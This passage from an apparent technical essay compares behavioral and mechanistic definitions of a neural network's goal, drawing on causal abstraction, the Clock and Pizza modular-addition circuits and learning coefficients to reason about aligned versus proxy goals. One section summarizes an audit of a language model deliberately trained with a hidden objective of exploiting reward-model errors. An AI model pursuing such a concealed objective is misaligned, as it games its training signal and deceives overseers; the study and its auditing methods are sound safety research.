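These classes don't match the behavioral ones. Mice A and C belong to the same class because both have the cheese as their target, even though C gets stuck in dead ends that A avoids. Mouse D makes the same moves as A in training but belongs to a different class because it has a different target.

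The looser version also fits the intuition behind Block's argument, because a machine that looks up its moves in a table represents no objective and so has no goal. But any network without an identifiable objective then has no goal either, however purposeful it looks, so the rule cannot sort such networks by goal.

We also can't ignore the rest of the network completely. Suppose one tanh unit carries the value of stepping to the right, and the later weights make the mouse choose the move with the highest value. The sign flip that Farrugia-Roberts describes would make the unit carry the opposite value and the later weights favor low values, without changing the function. The result is much like Armstrong and Mindermann's mouse with both its reward and its planner reversed. It would be odd to say that the flip had reversed the mouse's goal. A number inside a network stands for something good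 or bad only because of how the rest of the network uses it, so a goal component has to include at least that link to the planner.

### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network runs a particular algorithm. One writes the algorithm with named variables and maps the activity of certain units to the value of each variable. The claim holds if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network.

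To test whether some group of units in mouse A's network holds the variable "target", a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Run the network on a maze with the cheese at the bottom left, and record the activity of those units.
2. Run it on a second maze with the cheese at the top right, but overwrite the units with the recorded activity.
3. Run the algorithm on the second maze with "target" set to the bottom left.
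4. Compare the two moves.

If the hypothesis is right, the mouse now heads for the bottom left, where there is no cheese. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. A score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect on both (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*). Trying them all is often impractical, so researchers usually estimate the score from a random sample of inputs. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the map, and allows one variable to be spread over many units. Nobody has a systematic way to choose which algorithms to test.

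The procedure works for both versions of mechanistic individuation. Two networks count as running the same algorithm only if every variable aligns, but they share a goal component if "target" alone does. The procedure can also test cases that behavioral testing can't, because overwriting the units can put the network in a state that no maze would produce.

### Altering the input instead

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, define mechanistic similarity in a way that doesn't require looking inside the network. They assume that independent attributes, such as an object's shape and its background, generate each input. An intervention changes only one attribute. A network is invariant to an intervention if the intervention doesn't raise its average loss, and two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions.

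Despite its name, this criterion depends on how networks respond to altered inputs, so it amounts to behavioral individuation with a carefully chosen set of inputs $X$. Langosco and colleagues applied much the same test when they moved the cheese out of the corner, which reduced the corner-going agent's reward but would not have reduced a cheese-seeker's. Mice A and B are similar by this criterion because they share every invariance. In one respect the criterion is even coarser than comparing outputs, because two networks that both lose accuracy when the background changes are considered similar even if they make different mistakes.

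The definition does offer a way to study where such networks lie in parameter space. In their main experiments, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to photographs, in a position that depended on the correct label. Networks trained with the box came to rely on it, while networks trained without it ignored it. The researchers then looked for low-loss paths between the two kinds of network. Along a straight path, each weight changes at a constant rate from its value in one network to its value in the other. A quadratic path bends toward a third point, which the researchers trained to keep the loss low along the path.

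They easily found quadratic low-loss paths between networks that relied on different attributes, but no straight ones, even after reordering the hidden units to align the networks as closely as possible. Earlier mathematical results imply that some continuous low-loss path always exists if the network has enough surplus parameters. Two networks with different goals can therefore lie in a single connected valley of the training loss, and the training loss need not mark the boundary between the two goals' regions. The difference appears on altered inputs, where the loss does change along the path.

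The paper's abstract states as a result that the lack of a straight path between two networks implies that they use different mechanisms. The body presents this as a conjecture, demonstrated for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and supported by experiments in other settings. The converse can fail, since networks with different mechanisms may be connected by a straight path if the mechanisms are about equally complex.

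Their experiments on further training bear most directly on goals. They took networks that had learned from images of which 60% contained the box, and trained them further on 2,500 images without it. With ordinary further training at a moderate learning rate, accuracy on images without the box reached 75.7%, but the network still relied on the box. Accuracy fell to 23.6% when the box was in a random position, and when they replaced the photograph but kept the box, the network gave the answer that matched the box 83.4% of the time. Lubana and colleagues then added two terms to the loss. One rewards a barrier on the straight line back to the old network, and the other brings the internal representations of images with and without the box closer together. Accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 73.4%, and the network followed the box on replaced photographs only 8.75% of the time, which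 is about chance for ten classes.

### Two ways to add on a clock

None of those experiments compares networks that give identical answers by different algorithms. The best-studied example of such networks comes from modular addition, which works like a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this addition with 59 numbers instead of 12. There are only 59 × 59 possible inputs, so one can check every answer.

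Zhong and colleagues studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's attention mechanism lets it multiply parts of its input together. Earlier work had found that transformers use this to run what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, which places each number on a circle, adds the angles and reads off the result. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, so the answer is 1.

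When attention was replaced with a fixed average, the networks learned a different algorithm, called Pizza. It also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling this angle gives 30°. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network only has to find which slice of the disc the midpoint is in. This needs an operation like absolute value, which ordinary units can do easily.

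The Pizza algorithm has a weak spot. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the exact center of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the sums differ. More generally, for numbers $a$ and $b$, a candidate answer $c$ and a circle on which neighboring numbers are an angle $w$ apart, the algorithms give $c$ the scores

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\right| \cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

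The extra factor is the length of the line from the center to the midpoint. It shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, which gives the correct answer a smaller lead over the others. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left a network running the Pizza algorithm with one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

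Two measurements distinguish the algorithms. The first is how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the two inputs' internal representations, which was 99% for the typical Pizza network and 33% for the typical Clock network. The second is how little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers, from 0 if it depends only on distance to 1 if distance has no effect. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Increasing how much attention a network kept produced a sharp transition from Pizza to Clock, which came at a higher level of attention in wider networks. Some networks appeared to mix the two algorithms. Many fit neither description, since only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles.

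These networks behave identically if only their answers count, but their outputs alone distinguish them if the probabilities they assign must also match within a small tolerance $\delta$. Zhong and colleagues' evidence for a difference in mechanism is partly behavioral. They define Pizza by its output pattern rather than its internal circuit and, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, they established the doubling step by treating one layer as a black box and listing its outputs for every input.

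McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) question how deep the difference between Clock and Pizza goes. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both circuits implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder gives a set of candidates, and only one number is in both sets. In trained networks, each unit responds to a looser set of candidates, and the right answer scores highest when a handful of these sets are combined. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. They compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that run the same search algorithm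 but store their intermediate results in different data structures.

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, argues that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. They examined the units in the layer after attention, each of which receives approximately a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. If the two waves peak at the same place, the units that share a frequency depend on $a$ and $b$ only through the sum of the two points on the circle, and the internal states fill a flat disc, as in Pizza. If the peaks are unrelated, the states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Networks with full attention and networks with none both produced the disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each. This was true even of a Clock network and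 a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Only networks that received the two inputs side by side, without adding them first, produced the torus.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the comparison on hundreds of networks and measured how much the distributions of their units' peaks differed. The distance between the two attention types was about 0.02, compared with roughly 0.10 to 0.12 between either of them and a simpler network that just adds its inputs. Even the smallest difference was statistically significant, so the two attention types are very similar but not identical. Zhong and colleagues also found a gap in the outputs, 0.17 against 0.85, which shows that networks can have similar representations in one layer and still differ later on.

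The disagreement is partly about the level of description. A behavioral definition requires choosing inputs, a tolerance and permitted policies, and the same-algorithm version also requires choosing a level. Any two networks with different weights run different algorithms if the description is fine enough, while mice A and B run the same algorithm if it is as coarse as "find a route and follow it".

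### Similar dynamics, different behavior

If a network's algorithm determines its outputs, then conditions that make networks' algorithms more alike should also make their behavior more alike. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) provide a rough test of this in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process input one time step at a time and carry an internal state forward. The four tasks came from neuroscience: remembering the latest signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating waves of a given frequency, and tracking a position from speed and direction. The researchers stopped training at a fixed loss for each task so that the networks they compared performed about equally well.

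They then measured how much the networks in each group of 50 differed from one another. To compare behavior, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured the spread in loss across networks. To compare internal dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to how each network's activity changes from one step to the next, then measured the distance between the rules after rotating them into the best alignment. To compare weights, they reordered the networks' units to match as well as possible and measured the distance between the weights.

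| Change in training | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights | Variety in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalties favoring simpler connections | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Feature learning is how much training changes a network's internal features from their random starting state. When Huang and colleagues strengthened it, the networks' dynamics became more alike, but their behavior on trials longer than those in training became more varied. They suspect that the networks overfit the training trials and so failed on the longer ones to very different degrees.

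The researchers compared the networks' dynamics on the training task, so a mechanism shared there may not carry over to other inputs. Their measure also gives an average distance, and networks that are close on average can still differ in a way that matters later. The tasks did not offer a choice between goals either, and the researchers list tasks with several distinct solutions as future work. The finding still raises the concern that a corner-seeker and a cheese-seeker, trained with the cheese always in the corner, could have nearly the same internal activity in every training maze.

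### Finding a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether people could discover a language model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The language model came to do whatever it had learned reward models rate highly, including things that training had never rewarded. Four teams then investigated it without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model inputs and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

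The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the comparison can't isolate the value of examining the model's internals and doesn't clearly favor a mechanistic definition. Their methods included searching that data, probing the model's behavior, and analyzing its internal features. The objective also had a behavioral signature, which Marks and colleagues had confirmed on inputs unlike those in training. The fourth team's failure shows that such a signature can be hard to find, even when someone who knows what to look for can demonstrate it. Access to the weights can provide valuable evidence about a goal whether it is defined by mechanism or by behavior.

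### When several mechanisms pass the same test

Sorting networks by mechanism works only if the tests assign each network to one class. Méloux and colleagues checked this on networks small enough for an exhaustive search. They trained one with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler operations compute this, such as "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

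They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that each gave the right answer for every test input on their own. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a combination of logical operations in about 536 ways. Starting from algorithms, they tried two candidates and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each candidate.

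Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and units from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different units, but this ambiguity doesn't matter for the strict version, which sorts networks only by algorithm. It does matter that two algorithms both matched one network perfectly. That network belongs to two classes, so the sum given earlier for $Z_n(U)$ would count it twice, and the probabilities of the algorithms could add up to more than the probability of the behavior.

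In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, under assumptions they call reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between units and variables can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose, for example, that every maze puts the network in a different internal state. A complicated enough map could identify the maze from the state and compute the value of any variable in any algorithm, so the map would perform the computation that the test attributes to the network. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is similar, since any reward function fits any policy if there are no limits on the planner.

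Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which read a variable off as a weighted sum of activity. Sutter and colleagues argue that the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and that without this restriction there is no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Linear tests remain usable despite their result, provided that networks store the relevant information linearly. A mechanistic definition of a goal therefore depends on an assumption about how networks encode information, much as a behavioral definition depends on one about the agent's competence.

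Méloux and colleagues discuss several other replies. One is to accept many explanations as long as each allows useful predictions or control. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix a network, but not for someone who needs to assign it to one region. Another is to choose the simplest explanation, but simplicity did not single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good enough reason to reject a completely different algorithm. Stricter tests look more promising. They could require an explanation to account for every unit, including the ones it leaves out, or require several independent kinds of evidence to agree.

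The ambiguity may also be mostly a feature of tiny networks with a single simple task. Training a network on up to four logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear at scale needs to show why it would.

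The goal-component version leaves less to determine, because two explanations that place "target" in different units can still agree that the target is the cheese. It is ambiguous only if "cheese" and "corner" both pass, which happens when the cheese is always in the corner. The target is then the same cell in every maze under either hypothesis, so swapping the units that hold it changes nothing, as both hypotheses predict. To tell them apart, researchers have to move the cheese out of the corner before they record the activity, just as they would in a behavioral test.

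## Can networks that behave identically differ in complexity?

They can, if complexity means the learning coefficient $\lambda$, and a model with two weights is enough to show it. Call the weights $a$ and $b$, and let the model compute

$$f(x) = a\,b^2\,x,$$

which means that it multiplies its input by $b$, by $b$ again, and then by $a$. Suppose the correct output is always zero. The model is then exactly right on every possible input whenever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$. These solutions form two lines that cross at the origin. They all belong to one functional equivalence class, so no behavioral test can tell them apart.

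### Two ways to output zero

If the square of the input averages 1, the average squared error is $a^2b^4$. Near the solution $(a,b) = (0,1)$, $b^4$ is about 1, so the error is about $a^2$. Near the solution $(1,0)$, $a^2$ is about 1, so the error is about $b^4$. These match the earlier examples $w_1^2$ and $w_1^4$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 near $(0,1)$ and 1/4 near $(1,0)$.

Watanabe (2024) gives the general rule in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*. If the loss is a product of even powers, $w_1^{2k_1} \cdots w_d^{2k_d}$, and the prior is smooth and positive, then $\lambda$ at the origin is the smallest value of $1/(2k_j)$. For $a^2b^4$ the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, so $\lambda$ is 1/4 there too. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a change of coordinates can bring any real-analytic loss into this form, but the rule then needs an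 extra term for how the change stretches volume.

If we draw a unit square around each solution and set $\varepsilon$ to 1/10,000, the low-error points fill about 2.7% of the square around $(0,1)$ and 20.7% of the square around $(1,0)$. A region's posterior weight is roughly proportional to the volume of points in it whose error is within $1/n$ of the minimum, so at $n = 10{,}000$ the square around $(1,0)$ has about eight times the weight of the other. The ratio grows as $n^{1/4}$, which is 10 at that sample size, but its exact value also depends on where we draw the squares. More data cannot reverse the advantage, because both solutions fit every dataset equally well.

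Counting free weights would miss the difference, since each line leaves exactly one weight free. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that the loss must be a sum of squares for $\lambda$ to amount to a count of the parameters that matter. The difference here comes from the fourth power in the loss.

The two solutions also work differently inside, though only trivially. At $(0,1)$ the input reaches the last weight unchanged, and that weight multiplies it by zero. At $(1,0)$ the first multiplication already makes it zero. Overwriting the number that reaches the last weight would therefore change the output at $(1,0)$ but not at $(0,1)$.

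### Two ways to discard an input

Networks that compute something other than a constant zero can also behave identically but differ in complexity. One example is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another. Extra layers don't let it compute any new functions, but they make the set of solutions more complicated. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) uses such networks as a benchmark because mathematicians can calculate their learning coefficients exactly.

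Take a network with two layers of three units each. It receives three numbers and has to pass on the first and replace the other two with zeros. Here are two of the ways to do it:

| Network | First layer | Second layer | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late discarding | Keeps all three numbers | Discards the second and third | 9/2 |
| Split discarding | Discards the third | Discards the second | 4 |

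We can get these values by counting. The network has 18 weights, and its overall matrix has nine entries that must be correct. In the late-discarding network, for any small change to the first layer, exactly one change to the second layer undoes it. Nine directions therefore leave the error unchanged and the other nine raise it, which gives $\lambda = 9/2$.

In the split-discarding network, one of the nine entries governs how much of the third input reaches the second output. Both layers block that route, so a small leak in one has no effect unless the other leaks too. If the other eight entries are correct, this one is too, so only eight directions raise the error, which gives $\lambda = 4$.

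Both networks compute the same function for all inputs, but the odds in favor of the neighborhood of the network that discards the split grow as $n^{1/2}$, which is a factor of 100 at 10,000 samples, ignoring constant factors. Researchers could also detect the difference in mechanism, because the third input is present in the middle of only one network.

Some internal differences leave $\lambda$ unchanged. Rotating the three middle units of either network and applying the reverse rotation to the next layer changes neither the function nor $\lambda$. Swapping hidden units or flipping their signs in the tanh networks that Farrugia-Roberts studied also preserves both. In general, a smooth, reversible change of the weights that never alters the function moves the low-loss region without changing the aspect of its shape that $\lambda$ measures.

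For most networks nobody can calculate $\lambda$, so researchers estimate it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced the LLC as a complexity measure for neural networks. The usual estimate starts from a trained network with weights $w_0$, samples weights near it from a tempered posterior, and records how far the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average } L_n(w) - L_n(w_0)\big),$$

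where $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favors low loss. A wide valley gives a small rise and a low estimate. In their gridworld, Elliott and colleagues saw such an estimate fall while the agent's policy stayed nearly constant.

Comparing two implementations by their estimated $\lambda$ can exaggerate the gap between them, because the estimation errors depend on how flat the valley is. When Hitchcock and Hoogland checked estimates against exact values, the standard sampler, a form of Langevin dynamics, consistently underestimated $\lambda$ at the flattest solutions, where $\lambda$ is lowest, but was accurate at others. Two adaptive samplers overestimated it at the less flat solutions.

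### Programs with misreadings

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) asks the same question about programs, because people have a clearer idea of what it means for two algorithms to differ than for two networks. Its programs are Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape. At each step, a table of rules determines which symbol the machine writes, which state it enters and which way it moves, based on its current state and the symbol it reads.

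A table of rules is discrete, so it has no neighborhood whose volume one could measure. Murfet and Troiani create one using a universal machine, which runs other machines by reading their rules off a description tape. They replace each entry on the tape with a probability distribution, and the machine draws a fresh sample each time it uses the entry. For example, the instruction "enter the state accept" might be read correctly with probability 0.99 and misread as "enter the state reject" with probability 0.01. The error probabilities vary continuously, so they serve as the weights, and an ordinary program is the point where all of them are zero.

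The loss near a correct program behaves, up to constant factors, like

$$H(w) = \text{average over inputs } x \text{ of } \big(\text{probability of a wrong output on } x\big)^2.$$

An error syndrome is a record of which readings went wrong in a run, and how. The term comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. The influence function $g_i(x)$ counts the syndromes with a single error, of type $i$, that make the output wrong on input $x$. Murfet and Troiani prove that the second derivatives of $H$ at the program are

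$$\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} = 2 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } g_i(x)\,g_j(x).$$

An error that never affects the output leaves the loss flat in its direction, at least to second order. If two errors make the output wrong on the same inputs and equally often, together they contribute one curved direction instead of two. The loss curves in every direction only if each entry of the program affects the output in its own way. Higher derivatives depend similarly on combinations of errors, so the shape of the loss near a program reflects how the program's parts work together.

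### How error correction lowers the coefficient

Suppose a program still gives the right output on every input after any $C$ misreadings. A wrong output then takes at least $C+1$ misreadings. If each has a probability of about $p$, the probability of a wrong output is at most of order $p^{C+1}$, and its square is of order $p^{2(C+1)}$. The loss therefore stays below $\varepsilon$ while every error probability is below roughly $\varepsilon^{1/(2(C+1))}$. With $d$ possible types of error, this region has a volume of about $\varepsilon^{d/(2(C+1))}$, so

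$$\lambda \le \frac{d}{2(C+1)}.$$

With no error correction, the bound is the regular value $d/2$. Tolerating one error halves the bound to $d/4$, for the same reason that the loss $b^4$ has a coefficient half as large as the loss $a^2$.

No program can correct an error in the last entry it uses to set its final state, because no step remains in which to fix it. The bound therefore applies to a restricted model, in which Murfet and Troiani allow errors only in a chosen set of entries and assume that the universal machine reads the rest perfectly.

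Their main example is a machine called detectA, which accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains at least one A. Its six rules can be misread in 30 different ways. Murfet and Troiani run it for two steps on each of the six strings with one or two letters and find that 24 of the misreadings never change the output when they occur alone. Some of these affect rules the machine cannot reach in normal operation. Others change what it writes in a place it never reads again. If only these 24 misreadings can occur, the machine corrects any error that occurs alone, so $\lambda$ is at most $24/4 = 6$. A regular model with 24 parameters would have $\lambda = 12$.

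In the full model, the loss has second-order curvature in only four of the 30 directions. Three of the six remaining misreadings cause errors only on the string BA, so their influence functions are multiples of one another and yield a single curved direction. These results fit the claim that flatness reflects structure. But 6 is only an upper bound, and it comes from a model in which the most important entries are immune to error. Murfet and Troiani did not calculate $\lambda$ for the full machine.

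### Two machines that look for an A

The abstract of *Programs as Singularities* states that two algorithms with the same predictions can have different geometries, and that the posterior can therefore distinguish between them. This is the argument we used for $ab^2x$, since two correct programs also fit every dataset equally well.

The argument is valid, but it needs a pair of programs with different coefficients, and the paper's worked examples don't include one. Murfet and Troiani do compare detectA with a second machine, found by random search in an earlier project, that accepts the same strings. detectA stops when it reaches an A. The second machine erases the letters as it reads them and, once it has found an A, turns around and keeps moving left.

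Murfet and Troiani compare the two machines in only one direction, the misreading that makes the machine stay in "reject" when it reads its first A. In both machines this entry has eight chances to go wrong during a two-step run, and only one of them changes an output, again on the string BA. The influence functions are identical, so $\lambda = 1/2$ for both. They conclude that the differences between the machines are irrelevant to errors in this entry. They calculate the other 29 directions only for the original machine, so the comparison is incomplete. The small linear networks are better evidence that networks that behave identically can have different coefficients.

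The comparison does show that networks with equal learning coefficients can have different mechanisms. The corridor mouse that always goes right, with its score of $d + a\tanh(bx + c)$, is another example. If $a = 0$, the cheese's position can be read from the hidden unit, but the unit doesn't affect the score. If $b = 0$, the unit's output doesn't depend on the position. The learning coefficient is 1 in both cases when measured with the cheese at both ends and a correct score of 1.

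*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives another example, a small network that has to compress six features into two dimensions. Two of its critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero, have the same coefficient of 8.5 but different losses, about 0.062 and 0.048. The coefficient alone therefore can't identify the network's mechanism.

### Structural Bayesianism

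Murfet and Troiani call their general view structural Bayesianism. The posterior depends on how the loss changes when the weights move slightly, and moving the weights of a network or a program slightly also changes its algorithm slightly. The usual rules for choosing between models therefore favor some internal structures over others, even when those structures produce identical predictions.

For someone who defines goals by mechanism, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ gives a reason to expect training to produce one algorithm more often than another, to the extent that training behaves like sampling from a posterior. Swapping internal states can show that two networks run different algorithms, but not which one training is more likely to produce. Because $\lambda$ is defined at a point in parameter space, researchers can measure it without first proposing an algorithm or matching units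 to variables. This avoids some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found.

However, $\lambda$ doesn't sort networks into classes. Someone must still decide whether late and split discarding, or the two corridor mice, count as different mechanisms. Given those classes, the learning coefficients show how the probability divides among them when $n$ is large. The full shape of the loss holds much more information than $\lambda$, including which errors interact, but most of that information affects the posterior only through smaller terms. Murfet and Troiani expect some of those terms to matter for programs and describe the learning coefficient as a starting point.

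They also write that the posterior concentrates on programs that predict "properly" as well as accurately. That word suggests more than the mathematics supports. A low coefficient means many small changes to the program leave its performance on the data nearly unchanged. Such a program might be robust, or it might have many parts that do nothing. We can't infer from either property whether a network pursues the goal its designers intended.

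### What the coefficient is relative to

A learning coefficient depends on both a program and how it is run. In an appendix, Murfet and Troiani say that it is probably unreasonable to expect a Turing machine to have a single geometry independent of how it is run. They describe a universal machine that recognizes part of a program, looks up the result in a built-in table and skips the computation. Errors in the skipped part could then have no effect, so the geometry would not reflect that part's structure. Ordinary universal machines can also give different geometries for the same program. A theorem limits how much the choice of universal machine can affect program length, but Murfet and Troiani know of no similar theorem for the geometry.

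The two-weight model has the same weakness. If $b^2$ were replaced with a single weight $c$, the model would compute $f(x) = acx$ and the error would be $a^2c^2$. With an ordinary smooth prior on $c$, both lines of solutions would have $\lambda = 1/2$ and the advantage of order $n^{1/4}$ would disappear. A new architecture with its own prior can therefore change $\lambda$, but relabeling the weights does not if the prior is transformed with them. In that case, the prior on $c$ would concentrate near zero and restore the value of 1/4 on the line $c = 0$.

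This is less of a problem for neural networks than for Turing machines, because engineers have already fixed the architecture and training moves through its weights. Within one architecture, we can meaningfully ask which of two implementations has the lower learning coefficient $\lambda$. But the answer may differ in another architecture, even one that can compute exactly the same functions, so an algorithm such as cheese-seeking has no $\lambda$ independent of the architecture.

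The coefficient also depends on the data. The 24 misreadings in detectA are harmless for six short strings and two steps of computation, but some could cause errors on longer strings. Suppose the cheese in the corridor is always at the right end during training, and the correct score there is 1. Fitting the data imposes a single condition on the four weights, and every network that meets it has $\lambda = 1/2$, whether or not it would follow the cheese to the left end. Any difference in the odds between these two kinds of network comes from the prior and from constants, and it doesn't grow as the mouse sees more of the same corridor.

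Murfet and Troiani describe programs that first classify their input and then pass it to one of two separate routines. An error in one routine can't affect inputs that go to the other, so if the data contain only one kind of input, varying the unused routine's parameters doesn't change the loss. A maze network might have one routine for mazes with the cheese in the corner and another for all other mazes. If it trains only on mazes with the cheese in the corner, and small changes to its weights never send those mazes to the wrong routine, then $\lambda$ is the same whether the unused routine leads to the cheese, to the corner or nowhere in particular.

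## How does the definition change which goals are compared?

Networks that behave identically can have different learning coefficients $\lambda$, so measuring one network isn't enough to determine $\lambda$ for a behaviorally defined goal. To compare two such goals, we need a rule for combining each goal's implementations.

### The simplest implementation decides

Suppose a behavioral class $U$ splits into $k$ implementations that don't overlap, with free energies $F_1, \dots, F_k$. Their posterior weights, $e^{-F_i}$, add up, which gives

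$$F_n(U) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-F_i}.$$

A sum of $k$ positive terms is at least as large as its largest term and at most $k$ times as large. The largest term here comes from the implementation with the lowest free energy, so

$$\min_i F_i - \log k \;\le\; F_n(U) \;\le\; \min_i F_i.$$

A class is at least as probable as its most probable implementation, and at most $k$ times as probable. Ten implementations can lower the free energy by at most $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. (A nat is one unit of free energy, the counterpart of a bit for natural logarithms.)

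The bounds hold even if the implementations overlap, because the class's weight is still at least that of its heaviest implementation and at most the sum of all their weights. They therefore apply even though two algorithms can match the same network, as Méloux and colleagues found.

If all the implementations have the same loss, their free energies differ mainly in the term $\lambda_i \log n$. This term grows with the sample size and $\log k$ doesn't, so for large $n$ the class's $\lambda$ is the lowest among its implementations. A similar result holds for a continuous family, which has no finite $k$. If the weights are bounded and the loss is real-analytic, finitely many coordinate patches are enough to analyze the set of minima, and the set's $\lambda$ is the smallest value in any patch.

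Even a perfect measurement of $\lambda$ at one trained network gives only an upper bound on the $\lambda$ of its behavioral class, because another network with the same behavior might have a lower $\lambda$.

### Three networks and a million samples

Imagine an aligned goal with two implementations, A30 and A60, and a proxy goal with one, P40. The numbers are their learning coefficients. All three have the same training loss, and we ignore constant terms for now. With a million samples, $\log n$ is about 13.8.

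| Implementation | Goal | $\lambda \log n$ | Share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A30 | Aligned | 414 | Nearly 1 |
| P40 | Proxy | 553 | $10^{-60}$ |
| A60 | Aligned | 829 | $10^{-180}$ |

Behavioral individuation puts A30 and A60 in one class. A60 adds almost nothing to the class's weight, so the class has a free energy of 414 and the aligned goal is favored over the proxy by 138 nats. Strict mechanistic individuation treats A30, A60 and P40 as separate goals, so we can compare A60 with P40, and the proxy is then favored by 276 nats.

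The posterior is the same under both definitions of "goal", so sampling from it would produce A30 almost every time under either. The behavioral comparison is about which goal a sampled network is likely to have, while the mechanistic one is about whether a particular way of pursuing the aligned goal is more probable than the proxy.

An answer to one question is easily mistaken for an answer to the other. Someone who thinks the aligned goal is complex may imagine a network like A60 pursuing it and correctly conclude that the proxy is simpler. But this doesn't rule out a simpler aligned implementation like A30. Showing that the proxy goal is favored at equal loss requires showing that every aligned implementation has a higher $\lambda$ than some proxy implementation. The reverse claim requires the same kind of proof, since the proxy might also have an implementation that nobody has thought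 of. A single network gives an upper bound on its class's $\lambda$, but a lower bound has to hold for every network in the class, including those nobody has seen.

The comparison between A60 and P40 still matters if training doesn't behave like posterior sampling. If the optimizer rarely reaches A30, training may produce one of the other two instead. In that case, the weight of each mechanism is more useful to know than the total weight of each goal.

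The definition also affects attempts to change which goal a network learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) propose choosing training data that raises the $\lambda$ of an unwanted solution. They study networks that classify strings of parentheses, where two rules fit the training data equally well. They represent each rule as a single point in parameter space, but acknowledge in a footnote that each is really a region.

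When a goal is defined as a region, data that works against it has to raise the $\lambda$ of all its simple implementations, since raising one may not be enough. Suppose an unwanted goal has implementations with $\lambda$ of 40 and 45, the wanted goal has one with $\lambda$ of 60, and new data raises the 40 to 80 without affecting the others. The unwanted goal's $\lambda$ is now 45, that of its next simplest implementation, so at a million samples its lead shrinks only from 276 nats to 207.

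### When the losses differ

A behavioral definition with some tolerance can include networks with slightly different losses, such as a cheese-seeker that occasionally takes a wrong turn. The value of $nL_i + \lambda_i \log n$ for the whole class is then approximately the lowest value among its implementations, and which implementation has the lowest value can change as $n$ grows.

Let A60 be the most accurate of the three networks, and give P40 an extra loss of 0.0002 and A30 an extra loss of 0.0005. Leaving out the loss they share, their free energies are:

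| Samples | A30 | P40 | A60 | Most probable goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 395 | 481 | 691 | Aligned |
| 1,000,000 | 914 | 753 | 829 | Proxy |
| 2,000,000 | 1,435 | 980 | 871 | Aligned |

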